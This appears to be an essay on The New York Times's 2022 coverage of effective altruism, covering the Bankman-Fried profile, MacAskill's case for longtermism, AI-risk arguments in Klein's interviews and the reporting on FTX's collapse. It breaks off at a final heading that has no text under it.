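# The New York Times and effective altruism in 2022, from longtermism to the FTX collapse

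## The movement and its main donor in The Times before August 2022

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. It grew out of a few small organisations in Oxford and the United States in the late 2000s. Its name comes from a December 2011 vote on what to call the charity that would employ the staff of two Oxford groups. Over the next decade the movement acquired billionaire donors, and in 2022 The New York Times gave it a good deal of attention. In May the paper profiled one of those donors, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. In August it published the philosopher William MacAskill's case for longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. In November it reported the bankruptcy of Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX.

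The movement's first big cause was global poverty. Holden Karnofsky and a co-worker, Elie Hassenfeld, started the charity evaluator GiveWell around 2007, after they failed to find a website that showed where a donation would help the most people. Charity raters at the time mostly compared overheads, which Karnofsky thought close to irrelevant. GiveWell looked instead for charities with strong evidence behind them, a low cost per person helped, and room to use more money. In *How to Do the Most Good* (2021), Karnofsky gave the Times columnist Ezra Klein the Against Malaria Foundation as an example of this method. An insecticide-treated bed net costs about $5 and often covers two people for several years, and GiveWell estimated that saving a life this way cost $3,000 to $5,000.

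The same habit of counting led some members to give higher priority to pandemics and artificial intelligence. People not yet born may vastly outnumber those alive today, and if they matter too, a small cut in the risk of human extinction starts to look like a better use of money than nets. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more* traces the AI strand to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on threats to humanity and to early research at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. Karnofsky, who also moved in this direction, went on to run Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has had a pandemic programme since about 2015, and by 2022 it had directed $260 million to risks from advanced AI. Such money supports the field of AI safety,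 which is research meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including through loss of human control.

Effective altruists saw careers, as well as donations, as a way to do good. MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and in 2012 he was touring universities to give talks on which jobs do the most good. One idea then under discussion was earning to give, or taking a highly paid job to donate much of the income. Before a talk in the Boston area, MacAskill had lunch with Bankman-Fried, then an undergraduate at MIT and a regular on an online forum about utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall.

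MacAskill described the lunch to the podcast host Spencer Greenberg (2024) in *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* He was most struck that Bankman-Fried's parents, both law professors at Stanford, had raised him to judge acts by their consequences. MacAskill had never met anyone else raised that way. At the time, Bankman-Fried cared mainly about farm animals and was considering politics and journalism alongside earning to give. Six months later, he told MacAskill that he had an internship at Jane Street, a trading firm. This impressed MacAskill, who was used to people nodding along and then doing nothing.

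Bankman-Fried then took a full-time job at Jane Street and gave away a large part of his salary. MacAskill did not know the exact share but thought half was plausible. Bankman-Fried founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, in 2017 and FTX, an exchange where other people could trade, in 2019. MacAskill got back in touch in early 2021, after the press had begun to put Bankman-Fried's wealth in the billions, largely to find out whether he still meant to give it away, and Bankman-Fried said he did. From about January 2022 MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to Bankman-Fried's foundation, whose new FTX Future Fund made grants for long-term causes. Before the collapse, Bankman-Fried also appeared on the 80,000 Hours podcast, whose host, Rob Wiblin, told listeners that Bankman-Fried had gone into business mainly to fund good projects.

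### Klein and Karnofsky, October 2021

Klein's interview with Karnofsky came out on 5 October 2021, seven months before The Times profiled Bankman-Fried. It is good evidence that someone on the paper's opinion side already took the movement seriously. Klein opened by saying that he had been "very influenced" by effective altruism over the past five or six years. He had also given a lot of money through GiveWell. He told listeners that effective altruists tend to end up focused on either bed nets or "killer artificial intelligence", and warned them that the episode would get strange.

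Karnofsky based his case for worrying about AI on economic growth. For much of history, he argued, more resources led to more people, who had more ideas, which produced more resources, so growth could reinforce itself. This feedback loop broke a couple of centuries ago, because people stopped having more children as they grew richer. An AI as good as humans at science and technology would restore the loop, since building more computers is much easier than raising more people. Changes that might otherwise be far off could then arrive within decades. Karnofsky thought such AI was more likely than not to be developed this century.

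His first worry about that world was misaligned AI, meaning systems that end up running things by goals nobody designed carefully and that are incompatible with human life going well. He also feared a race that the least careful developers would win.

Klein raised the objection that longtermist arithmetic is a kind of "mathematical moral blackmail", since a large enough number of future people can outweigh anything one might do for the living. He asked Karnofsky whether people should stop trying to build AI. Karnofsky said he would prefer a slow and deliberate approach, but the economic incentives were too strong for the whole world to hold off. Klein said he had a lot of trouble believing the wilder predictions but thought they were worth entertaining.

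A Times audience had therefore heard a sympathetic but not fully convinced host present AI risk as a moral cause and lay out the reasoning step by step. This was only one columnist on one podcast, however, and the paper keeps its opinion staff separate from its newsroom.

### The profile of 14 May 2022

The newsroom's profile of Bankman-Fried was *A Crypto Emperor's Vision: No Pants, His Rules*, by the paper's cryptocurrency reporter, David Yaffe-Bellany (2022). It describes Bankman-Fried in late April, hosting a conference in the Bahamas. He had shared a stage there with Tony Blair and Bill Clinton, and was waiting to do a comedy routine in shorts with Anthony Scaramucci, briefly a White House communications director. By the time the article ran, the mood had changed because TerraUSD, a token meant to hold a steady price, had collapsed and pulled Bitcoin down with it.

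Much of the profile is about how Bankman-Fried made decisions. He constantly asked colleagues for the expected value of a choice, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. (A ticket with a one in ten chance of paying $100, and nothing otherwise, has an expected value of $10.) When a colleague, Andy Croghan, urged him to get a haircut before his first television appearance, he answered that it had negative expected value, because it was important that people think he looked crazy. Croghan also said that the two of them deliberately wore shorts to meetings.

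Forbes put Bankman-Fried's fortune at $21.2 billion, and he had promised to give all of it away. He gave about $50 million in 2021, to causes including pandemics and AI research, and planned to give up to $1 billion in 2022. He had also spent $5.6 million supporting Joe Biden's presidential campaign. He funded a super PAC (a political committee that may spend without limit if it does not coordinate with candidates) that had spent more than $10 million on Carrick Flynn, a congressional candidate in Oregon who shared his interest in preventing the next pandemic. Bankman-Fried said that the spending had nothing to do with cryptocurrency. Flynn had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and few local people had heard of him. He lost the Democratic primary to Andrea Salinas, despite receiving support that MIT Technology Review estimated at $11 million.

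Bankman-Fried's $50 million in giving was about a quarter of one per cent of his $21.2 billion fortune. In 2021, as Blockworks later recalled, Forbes had counted $25 million in gifts, or 0.1 per cent of his wealth at the time, and placed him among the least generous people on its list of the 400 richest Americans. His promise could still have been sincere, since founders of fast-growing companies often give late and most of his wealth was on paper. But in May 2022 giving a billion dollars in a year was still a plan, and a reader could easily have thought he had already given on that scale.

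AI comes up once in the profile, as one of the things the $50 million paid for. Yaffe-Bellany did not explain what the AI research was for or why a cryptocurrency trader would care about it. The closest he came was quoting Bankman-Fried's remark about the future, which MIT Technology Review also quoted: "There are trillions of people who have not yet been born." Peter Singer, the Princeton philosopher whose work helped to start the movement, praised the giving, but he had urged Bankman-Fried to support charities for people in extreme poverty and was not sure he had convinced him.

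### FAIR's criticism

In November 2022, after FTX went bankrupt, Ari Paul (2022) criticized The Times's profile of Bankman-Fried in *While Crypto Bro Scammed Clients, Reporters Scammed Readers*, written for the media watchdog FAIR. He put the profile among the "silliest suck-ups" in the press and argued that The Times had largely embraced Bankman-Fried's picture of himself as "a straight-talking brainiac" who welcomed regulation. Paul also mocked the passage that traced Bankman-Fried's "pragmatic style" to his utilitarian parents. He added that neither this profile nor the admiring articles elsewhere had really examined whether the business was sustainable.

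FAIR's first criticism of the profile was too harsh. The brainiac line describes the role Bankman-Fried was playing, and Yaffe-Bellany told readers plainly that the awkwardness was part of a crafted image. Paul also left out the sceptics Yaffe-Bellany interviewed or cited. Opponents called the lobbying self-serving, and consumer advocates distrusted Bankman-Fried's efforts to win over Washington. He wanted the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a smaller and more lenient regulator than the Securities and Exchange Commission, to oversee more of the industry. He also wanted it to let FTX offer Americans leveraged trades, in which a customer borrows to make a bigger bet and can lose the whole stake on a modest fall in price. About 80 per cent of FTX's revenue came from products that American rules did not allow. Lee Reiners, a former Federal Reserve official who taught at Duke Law School,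 said that most people making such trades would be inexperienced and that he did not think the product suited anyone.

Paul's complaint about the business is much harder to answer. Reiners and the consumer advocates worried that customers would lose money on bad bets at an exchange that otherwise worked as advertised. Singer objected to where the donations went. Nobody in the article asked whether customers' deposits were still there. Bankman-Fried said the platform was safe, and Yaffe-Bellany printed this assurance, without checking whether it was true, next to Reiners's warning.

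Paul had the benefit of hindsight, but others had criticized The Times's coverage of cryptocurrency before FTX collapsed. In March 2022 The Times gave a whole section of a Sunday edition to a 14,000-word guide to cryptocurrency by its columnist Kevin Roose. About fifteen researchers and critics responded with *The Edited Latecomer's Guide To Crypto*, which complained that Roose seemed to have consulted no one with a less than rosy view. The Times was not unusual. In *How SBF fooled everyone*, Jeff John Roberts (2022) counted himself among those fooled, though he edited Fortune's cryptocurrency coverage and had spent more than an hour with Bankman-Fried that July. Jessica Lessin, in *The Press Failure That Led to FTX*, included herself and her own publication, The Information, in the failure.

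### FTX and Alameda

A good part of the profile covers Alameda, but as backstory. Yaffe-Bellany described the Berkeley office, the beanbag chair where Bankman-Fried slept, and the trade that made the firm's name. Bitcoin cost about 10 per cent more in Japan than in the United States, and Alameda earned $20 million in three weeks by buying it in the United States and selling it in Japan. The profile hardly mentions Alameda after the point where Bankman-Fried hands the firm over to colleagues and builds FTX.

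Alameda was still operating. Bankman-Fried owned 90 per cent of it, and it was FTX's largest customer, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX*, a teaching case from MIT's business school (Shroff and Reavis, 2024). An exchange holds other people's money and matches their trades, while a trading firm bets for its own profit. Someone who controls both has a motive to favour the trading firm over the exchange's other customers, and can get at their deposits. The two firms also depended on each other through FTT, a token issued by FTX that gave holders discounts on trading fees. Alameda held 60 to 70 per cent of all FTT and could borrow more easily because of it, so its credit depended on confidence in FTX.

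A reporter in May 2022 probably could not have found the fraud itself, because part of it was in the software. Nishad Singh, the FTX engineering chief whom Yaffe-Bellany quoted about queuing at banks in the early days, later admitted writing code that let Bankman-Fried divert customers' funds to Alameda. Singh also admitted inflating FTX's 2021 revenue by about $50 million to raise it above $1 billion, which casts doubt on the $1.1 billion that Yaffe-Bellany reported.

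Investors and executives told Luisa Beltran (2022), in *A closer look at Sam Bankman-Fried's Alameda Research*, that people throughout the industry knew how close FTX and Alameda were. Fortune (2022) later recounted that questions about the relationship were building by late August and that Bankman-Fried gave a long interview to dispel them. In May a reporter could at least have asked who owned Alameda and on what terms it traded.

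An episode from Alameda's past would also have changed how the passage on expected value read. In early 2018, as trading losses mounted, Bankman-Fried told his managers that he had lost track of more than $4 million of the cryptocurrency XRP. According to Shroff and Reavis, he put the chance of finding it at 80 per cent and said they should therefore count themselves as still having 80 per cent of it, which did not reassure the managers. That April, his co-founder Tara Mac Aulay, most of the management team and half the employees quit. The XRP later turned up, and Alameda became profitable again.

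The people who left might not have given The Times much warning, though. MacAskill told Greenberg that during the dispute they had called Bankman-Fried reckless and uninterested in management, and in hindsight he thought the episode foreshadowed what came later. But by the time FTX was thriving, the ones he was still in touch with had mostly decided that they had misjudged Bankman-Fried or that he had grown up. Some traded on FTX, and one kept most of his life savings there.

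## MacAskill's case for longtermism in August 2022

On 5 August 2022, less than three months after the profile of Bankman-Fried, The Times published *The Case for Longtermism* online. It was a guest essay, the paper's term for an opinion article by someone outside its staff, and it led the Sunday Opinion section that weekend. MacAskill, the movement's best-known philosopher, adapted it from part of his new book, *What We Owe the Future*, which came out in the United States on 16 August.

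MacAskill had spent a long time preparing for this. In Shelf Awareness' *William MacAskill*, an interview with a book-trade newsletter, he said that he had started the book five years earlier. He estimated that he and his helpers had put more than a decade of full-time work into it, almost two years of that on fact-checking. He planned the publicity carefully too. Months ahead, he asked effective altruists to pre-order the hardcover, so that booksellers would not treat it as just another philosophy book and it might reach the Times bestseller list. He hoped this would get journalists talking about longtermism. The book reached number 7 on the hardcover non-fiction list, with the dagger that the paper prints when some shops report bulk orders. (His launch team said that bulk orders, for events and student reading groups, made up a minority of sales.)

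The Times was one of many outlets to cover the book's launch. Lewis-Kraus (2022) profiled MacAskill for The New Yorker in *Do Better*. Time (2022) ran Naina Bajekal's cover story on the movement, and Vox published a history of how effective altruism had become a billion-dollar force. Reich and Manuali, reviewing the book for Democracy in *The Long Long Long Run*, could not remember a philosophy book with a splashier arrival, and thought it raised the question of whether philosophers should be salespeople.

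### The argument and its arithmetic

MacAskill begins by asking readers to imagine living through every human life so far, one after another, an idea he credits to the writer Georgia Ray in the endnotes of *What We Owe the Future*. He then asks them to imagine living all the future lives as well. Someone who expected to do that would presumably want people today to emit less carbon dioxide and to be very careful with technologies that could cut the future short.

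MacAskill argues that future people count, that there could be very many of them, and that people alive today can make their lives better. To support the first claim, he describes a hiker who drops a glass bottle and leaves the shards on the path. A child might cut herself on them next week or in a hundred years, and he thinks the injury would be equally bad either way.

The media scholar Dave Karpf was not persuaded. In *Against Jackpot-Longtermism*, he pointed out that if the broken glass lies there for a century, many other people will have had the chance to sweep it up, so they bear part of the responsibility. This is a fair point about blame, but the person who is cut is hurt just as much. The point also doesn't apply to human extinction, since nobody would be left to clean up afterwards.

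Karpf's other proposal would weaken the argument more. He wanted to discount the interests of future people, at a rate that rises the further away they are. He gave no figure, but even a flat 1 per cent a year would give a million years of future people only about as much total weight as a single century of people counted in full. The drawback is that, at that rate, a death 750 years from now would count for roughly one two-thousandth of a death today, purely because of its date.

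MacAskill supports the claim about numbers with a calculation. He supposes that humanity lasts only as long as a typical mammal species, about a million years, and that the population falls to a tenth of its current size. In round figures:

- Years of human life so far: about 4 trillion.
- Years of human life to come: 0.8 billion people × 1 million years = 800 trillion.
- Share still to come: 800 ÷ 804, or about 99.5 per cent.

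If all of human history were one person's life, that person would now be four or five months old. What We Owe The Future has slightly more exact inputs in its endnotes, 775 million people and 3.7 trillion years, and they produce the same percentage. (The note has the ratio backwards. The past is about 0.5 per cent of the future, and the note has it the other way round.)

MacAskill also simplified by giving humanity a full million more years, although by his own dating it has already existed for 300,000. Our World in Data uses the same mammal benchmark but subtracts the years already lived. Doing that here lowers the share only slightly, to about 99.3 per cent. His scenario is modest by the standards of the field. Newberry, in *How many lives does the future hold*, put the expected number of future lives at around 10^30, but warned that the estimate was speculative.

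The calculation depends far more on whether humanity survives. If 8 billion people lived for one more century and then humanity ended, only about a sixth of all human life would lie ahead. Some readers who commented on the Times's website expected something like that. One said they would be surprised if humanity outlasted the century, and effective altruists who read the comments found many similarly fatalistic. Fatalism lowers the expected number of future people, but it is a reason to ignore the risks only if nothing can reduce them, and MacAskill spent much of the essay discussing things that might.

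Many of the other commenters worried about overpopulation, and the most recommended comment was about people using up shared resources. MacAskill's calculation didn't depend on a crowded planet, since he had assumed a population nine tenths smaller. A harder complaint to answer was that he counted only humans. The essay mentions animals only in passing, in a reference to factory farming. If their suffering also matters, we can't judge whether the future will be good from its size alone. MacAskill knew this was an open question, and he told Shelf Awareness that his favourite chapter of the book was about whether to expect a good or bad future.

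The claim MacAskill had doubted longest was that people today can improve future lives. He came to accept it because he thinks the present is a very unusual time. The world economy now doubles about every 19 years, whereas before the Industrial Revolution this took hundreds of years. Karpf suspected that people living now are flattering themselves, and that their actions matter about as much as those of their ancestors or descendants. Fast growth alone does not prove Karpf wrong, because a period of rapid change can still leave few permanent effects. MacAskill's case therefore requires particular events in the near future that nobody could later undo.

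### AI in the essay

MacAskill starts with fossil fuels as the familiar way of affecting the distant future, then turns to challenges he considers at least as important and often much more neglected. "Chief among these", he writes, is the development of advanced AI. He thinks bad political actors could use it to increase their power and hold on to it, perhaps for ever. People could also lose control of the AI systems themselves. He argues that once these systems are far more intelligent than humans, people might have as little power over their future as chimpanzees have over theirs, and the systems' goals might be worthless from a human point of view.

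MacAskill wants technical researchers to work out what goes on inside AI systems and to make them helpful, harmless and honest. He also calls for scholars and policymakers to design new ways to govern AI, and for leaders who will prevent arms races and wars between the great powers.

MacAskill's argument offers a reason, though a thin one, for Bankman-Fried's funding of AI research in May. He devotes three paragraphs to AI but does not estimate how likely people are to lose control, or when, or explain why a system that people had built would end up with goals they did not want. His proposals on pandemics are much more concrete: monitoring wastewater for new viruses, better protective equipment, and far-ultraviolet lamps that sterilise the air in a room. The one overall figure he gives is the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe from any cause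 in the next century.

MacAskill wrote that some experts put the chance of a third world war by 2070 at over 20 per cent. He then wrote that an all-out nuclear war could cause a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Some readers mistook the 20 per cent for the chance of a permanent collapse. That chance has to be lower than the chance of war, because the war would have to become an all-out nuclear one, bring down civilisation, and leave the survivors unable to rebuild.

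MacAskill was franker about AI with other effective altruists. That same month, he replied to *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022), an essay by Scott Alexander, a blogger popular in the movement. MacAskill wrote that most people working on existential risk, himself included, thought the large majority of it came from AI. He also wrote that many people "just hate the idea of AI risk", which they see as an obsession of tech bros or a doomsday cult. A Times reader would have learned that AI was at the top of his list, but not that he thought it outweighed everything else combined.

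MacAskill doesn't mention Bankman-Fried in the essay or say who was paying for longtermist work. The only fundraising he describes is for bed nets and deworming medicine. But his connection to Bankman-Fried's money was public. 80,000 Hours (2022) introduced him on its podcast that month as "an advisor to the new Future Fund".

Critics noticed longtermism's wealthy supporters, but focused on Elon Musk and Peter Thiel. Musk had called the book "a close match for my philosophy", and The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* treated this as the most revealing of the book's many endorsements. Karpf worried that longtermists were giving Musk and Thiel intellectual cover. Robert Wright, a journalist who replied to the essay in his newsletter, said the same two men funded philosophers in the field. Neither Karpf nor Wright mentioned Bankman-Fried.

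### Klein's interview

Klein (2022) interviewed MacAskill on 9 August, ten months after his episode with Karnofsky, and built the conversation around the three claims. In the episode's written introduction, The New York Times' *Three Sentences That Could Change the World — and Your Life*, Klein called the book the best distillation of longtermism he had read, and thought that taking its claims seriously was "a truly radical endeavor". He introduced MacAskill there as an Oxford professor, the director of a research foundation and an author, and did not mention the Future Fund.

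Klein's most awkward question for MacAskill was how to weigh the concerns of future generations against those of living people. He had raised much the same worry with Karnofsky when he spoke of moral blackmail. He also asked MacAskill which of today's practices future generations will see as people now see slavery, and who today's "moral weirdos" are, meaning people whose odd-sounding views may turn out to be right. His other questions were about which policies to push and which careers to choose.

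In his introduction, Klein overstated how far future people would outnumber the living. He imagined tens of trillions of them and put the ratio at something like a million to one. With about 8 billion people alive, it would be a few thousand to one. MacAskill's own million-year scenario works out at about 10 trillion people, or roughly 1,300 for each person alive today. That is still very large, but several hundred times smaller than Klein's ratio.

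### Are the living reason enough?

Wright replied within days of the essay with *The Case for Shorttermism* in Nonzero. He accepted MacAskill's philosophy and agreed that future generations deserve moral weight, but he doubted that talking about them would help prevent a catastrophe. A nuclear war, an engineered pathogen or a pandemic much deadlier than Covid could come within a decade or two, so people who care only about themselves and their families already have good reason to act.

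Wright thought longtermists had misread why people mostly don't act to prevent catastrophes. He cited Joan Rohlfing, the head of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, who put the chance of a catastrophic nuclear event this century at 40 per cent and said there was little money for preventing one. Wright argued that if this doesn't move parents, hearing about people who might be alive in 2323 won't either, and could even make a near danger sound remote. He blamed the inaction on conflict within and between countries, which uses up attention and makes the necessary treaties look hopeless.

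Wright left AI out of his list of dangers. Alexander had already made a similar argument about AI in April, citing a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052. He wrote that if those dates are about right, unaligned AI might kill "you and everyone you know", and that warning people of this gets their attention better than discussing their descendants in the year 30,000.

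Alexander also estimated the value of reducing such a risk if only living people count. A one in a million chance of preventing everyone's death is worth about 7,000 lives. Charities of the kind GiveWell recommends save that many for about $30 million. So a $30 million project that cuts the risk by more than one in a million does more good than spending the money on bed nets. Alexander suspected that the money could achieve far more. But the comparison depends on a very small probability, and he admitted that nobody can reliably calculate those.

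Alexander described a case where longtermists would choose differently from people who count only the living. Suppose a donor can either lift 1 billion people out of poverty for certain or remove a 1 per cent chance of a war that kills all 10 billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives, and someone who counts only the living would have no preference. A longtermist would remove the risk of war, because the war would also prevent every later generation from being born. Alexander thought real choices rarely look like this.

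MacAskill argues in the essay that present and future interests largely overlap, and he denies that longtermism means sacrificing the present for future generations. Air pollution from fossil fuels kills millions of people every year, so moving to clean energy helps both people alive today and their descendants. He says that preventing pandemics, controlling AI and lowering the risk of nuclear war would also help both.

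This concedes most of what Wright wanted. If the overlap is that large, a reader can support every policy in the essay without accepting longtermism. Longtermism adds a reason to spend much more on these policies than the benefits to the living would justify. That extra spending competes with other ways of helping the living, since money spent on AI research cannot also buy bed nets. MacAskill compares the two concerns to caring about one's own children and caring about strangers. He is right that neither rules out the other, but most parents spend far more on their children than on strangers.

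When writing to effective altruists, MacAskill put much less weight on the overlap. In his reply to Alexander, he wrote that he did not think people focused on the near term and people focused on the long term agree about what is best to do. Even if they did, he wrote, that would be "a very fragile state of affairs" that new evidence or more money could upset. In his main example, AI, people who care only about the present generation might decide that the benefits of advanced AI are worth a small risk of disaster, and try to build it faster. They might also worry less about an AI that stays under control but permanently locks in bad values, which MacAskill thought could destroy a large share of the future's value. He wanted people to care about the future itself, so that they would change their plans if the facts changed.

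These two positions are compatible, because people can agree on a list of problems and still disagree about how much to spend on each. But Times readers saw only the reassuring one. They also saw only the milder form of longtermism, which holds that protecting future generations is *a* key moral priority, and not what MacAskill calls strong longtermism, which holds that it is *the* key priority. He told Alexander that he preferred to promote the milder claim because he was more confident of it, and because in practice the stronger one mostly recommends the same actions. Reich and Manuali were therefore right that he had thought about how to sell the idea, although he also believed the version he promoted. Some commenters on the Times's website found the milder claim so obvious that they could not see why MacAskill had taken so long to accept it.

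## How The Times reported the collapse and who it held responsible

FTX seemed financially sound until nine days before it filed for bankruptcy. On 2 November 2022 CoinDesk, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that much of Alameda's assets consisted of FTT, a token issued by FTX itself. On 6 November Changpeng Zhao, who ran the rival exchange Binance and had once invested in FTX, announced that he was selling his FTT. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX could not pay them all. Zhao agreed to buy the exchange, then backed out after Binance found problems in its finances. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. According to Financial Times figures that Fortune repeated, its main exchange had $900 million in assets and $9 billion in liabilities.

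Within three days of the filing, The Times published two long articles about the failure. Nicholas Kulish wrote about its effect on effective altruism, and Yaffe-Bellany, who had written the May profile, interviewed Bankman-Fried. There were many complaints about Yaffe-Bellany's article but few about Kulish's.

### Kulish on the damage to the movement

Kulish's article *FTX's Collapse Casts a Pall on a Philanthropy Movement*, reprinted in Khaleej Times, begins with charities scrambling to replace millions of dollars that Bankman-Fried had promised them. Effective altruists were asking whether they had helped to make him look trustworthy. MacAskill and four others had resigned together from the FTX Future Fund on 10 November, the day before the bankruptcy filing. They warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its committed grants.

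The next day, 11 November, MacAskill wrote on Twitter that some of the goodwill towards FTX had come from its association with ideas he had spent his career promoting. "If that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed," he wrote. The "if" was reasonable because nobody had yet been charged. He did not respond to Kulish's request for comment.

Kulish then looked at who had received the money. The largest grant on the Future Fund's website was $15 million to Longview, a group that advises donors. Longview's listed advisers included Nick Beckstead, the chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and MacAskill, who also advised the foundation. The second largest grant was $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, where MacAskill chaired the British board and Beckstead chaired the American subsidiary. Kulish doesn't say whether either man took part in deciding on these grants. This matters because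 foundations often handle such conflicts by having the person sit out the decision. He does say that a significant share of the fund's grants went to building the movement rather than to work on its causes.

The foundation's three board members were Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda; Gary Wang, FTX's chief technology officer; and Nishad Singh, its engineering director. Kulish presented this as a lack of outside oversight, but the problem was more serious. According to Yaffe-Bellany's article, Ellison had told Alameda's staff on 9 November that four people knew Alameda was using FTX customers' money: herself, Bankman-Fried, Wang and Singh. By her account, the people giving out the foundation's grants answered to a board whose members all knew where money in Bankman-Fried's businesses was coming from.

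In May, Bankman-Fried told The Times he might give up to $1 billion during 2022. In October, the FTX Foundation said it had given away $140 million, $90 million of it through the Future Fund. Kulish could not establish how much of the $140 million had reached recipients, because some grants were due in instalments over several years.

He also had an unused interview to draw on. In October, a month before FTX failed, The Times had spoken to Bankman-Fried about effective altruism and asked whether he had set up an endowment, a fund that would keep paying for grants whatever happened to his business. Bankman-Fried said his giving was "more of a pay-as-we-go thing" because he was not "liquid enough" for an endowment. This meant that the foundation's promises depended on FTX, though his answer would have sounded ordinary at the time, since a founder's wealth is usually tied up in the company.

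Bankman-Fried had also given money to three news organisations, ProPublica, Vox and The Intercept, through a separate nonprofit called Building a Stronger Future. ProPublica was to receive $5 million to cover pandemics and biological threats, and its leaders told staff that the remaining two-thirds was on hold.

Kulish's article gave AI less prominence than MacAskill's August essay, which had put it first among the dangers to the future. The article mentioned AI safety as one of the topics that grantees worked on, and its only description of the danger was a phrase about "preventing artificial intelligence from running amok", in the same sentence as sending people to distant planets. That sentence was a fair summary of what some longtermists cared about, but the article gave readers who had missed the essay no reason to regret the loss of the grants.

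Kulish did not blame the movement's philosophy for the fraud. The sharpest comment he printed was about wealth. Benjamin Soskis, who studies philanthropy at the Urban Institute, said that young donors gain legitimacy from giving and that everyone has an incentive to let them make the decisions while the money lasts. Kulish did give MacAskill a large part in how it all began. He wrote that Bankman-Fried wanted to work on animal welfare and that MacAskill suggested he could do more good by earning a lot and giving it away. MacAskill later told Greenberg that Bankman-Fried was already considering earning to give, along with other careers, though in this account too MacAskill encouraged him.

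### The interview of 14 November

Yaffe-Bellany interviewed Bankman-Fried until past midnight on the Sunday after the bankruptcy. *How Sam Bankman-Fried's crypto empire collapsed* combines that conversation with interviews with nine of Bankman-Fried's colleagues and business partners. Bankman-Fried said that Alameda had built up a "margin position" on FTX, meaning that it had borrowed from the exchange, and that this was "substantially larger than I had thought it was". He regretted expanding too fast and said he would have caught the risk if he had concentrated more. Yaffe-Bellany mentions effective altruism once, as the commitment that held Bankman-Fried's circle of colleagues together, and doesn't mention AI.

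A writer at Gizmodo called this a "gauzy lens" and compared it to interviewing Bernie Madoff, who ran a Ponzi scheme, and concluding that he had made some bad investments. The writer's main example was the passage on the margin position, in which Yaffe-Bellany let Bankman-Fried describe Alameda's use of FTX's money as borrowing. Reuters had reported that at least $4 billion of FTX's funds, including customers' deposits, had gone to prop up Alameda, and an exchange cannot legally use deposits that way.

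Set against the whole article, this is only partly right. The first sentence that mentions Alameda would have been enough to alert a careful reader. In it Yaffe-Bellany says that a central question is whether FTX improperly used billions of dollars of customers' money to prop up Alameda, and that Bankman-Fried offered little detail on it. Yaffe-Bellany's summary line in The Times repeats the point. Later he answers the question. Alameda had taken out loans and spent the money on investments, lenders asked for it back when the market crashed in the spring, and Alameda used FTX customers' funds to pay them. He adds that FTX had lent Alameda as much as $10 billion, more than double the minimum that Reuters had reported. Gizmodo's writer mentions none of this. (Possibly The Times added it afterwards. The reprint that contains it dates from 16 November.)

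But the answer comes about thirty paragraphs after the question, following passages on the penthouse, the romances, the feud with Zhao and many of Bankman-Fried's regrets. A reader who stopped halfway would have seen Bankman-Fried as a young man who took on too much. The article ends with him playing a video game to unwind and posting cryptic tweets one letter at a time.

The article also gets the order of events wrong near the top, where it says a "run on deposits" left FTX with an $8 billion shortfall. A run can ruin a sound bank, because banks lend out most of their deposits and can't call all the loans back in a week. An exchange is supposed to keep its customers' assets, so it should be able to pay them all at once. The run on FTX revealed a shortfall that already existed. Gizmodo's writer saw this too, and pointed out that little of what FTX owned was worth anything. FTX valued its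 holding of Serum, a token it had created with Alameda, at $2.2 billion, when all the Serum on the market was worth $88 million.

Some of Gizmodo's other complaints were weaker. Yaffe-Bellany did attribute the phrase "conflict of interest" to critics instead of using it himself, but he also reported that a visitor had seen Ellison sitting within view of the exchange's trading data. Gizmodo was right that he left out the roughly $600 million that disappeared from FTX that weekend in an alleged hack.

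Robert Kuttner, co-editor of The American Prospect, thought the paper's coverage got worse after that. He objected to a later article on Alameda, which said that trouble in one company "shook up the other" as prices fell and, in its subheading, that things got out of control. Kuttner wrote that this made an illegal act sound like an accident. When customers asked for their money, Bankman-Fried didn't have it because he had been trading with it. Kuttner has a point about the passages he quotes, because falling prices, like the bank run, explain when FTX failed but not why the deposits were gone.

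Kuttner was angriest about an article on Gary Gensler, the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which reported that the collapse had raised questions about Gensler's effectiveness. Kuttner considered Gensler the one hero of the affair, an early sceptic whom Bankman-Fried had lobbied without success. The Times quoted Tom Emmer, a Republican congressman who suspected Gensler of helping FTX find loopholes. It did not mention that Emmer had led a letter pressing Gensler to back off, or that the campaign committee he headed had received $2.75 million from an FTX executive and the company's PAC, facts readers needed to judge his accusation.

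Kuttner blamed Yaffe-Bellany for much of this and called him a cheerleader for cryptocurrency. The May profile doesn't really fit that description, since it included sceptical lobbyists and consumer advocates. A simpler explanation is that Yaffe-Bellany had spent much of the year covering Bankman-Fried as a businessman and was slow to start writing about him as a suspect.

The Times gave Bankman-Fried another platform on 30 November, this time with tougher questions. The columnist Andrew Ross Sorkin interviewed him for 45 minutes at the paper's DealBook Summit, a business conference. Roberts (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried's big interview was a train wreck*, credited Sorkin with questioning him hard. Sorkin compared what had happened to a bank teller speculating with customers' deposits, which is a crime even if the teller means to put the money back. Bankman-Fried answered that the accounts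 had been complicated and hard to keep track of. The audience bothered Roberts because they laughed along and applauded at the end.

### Was the movement to blame?

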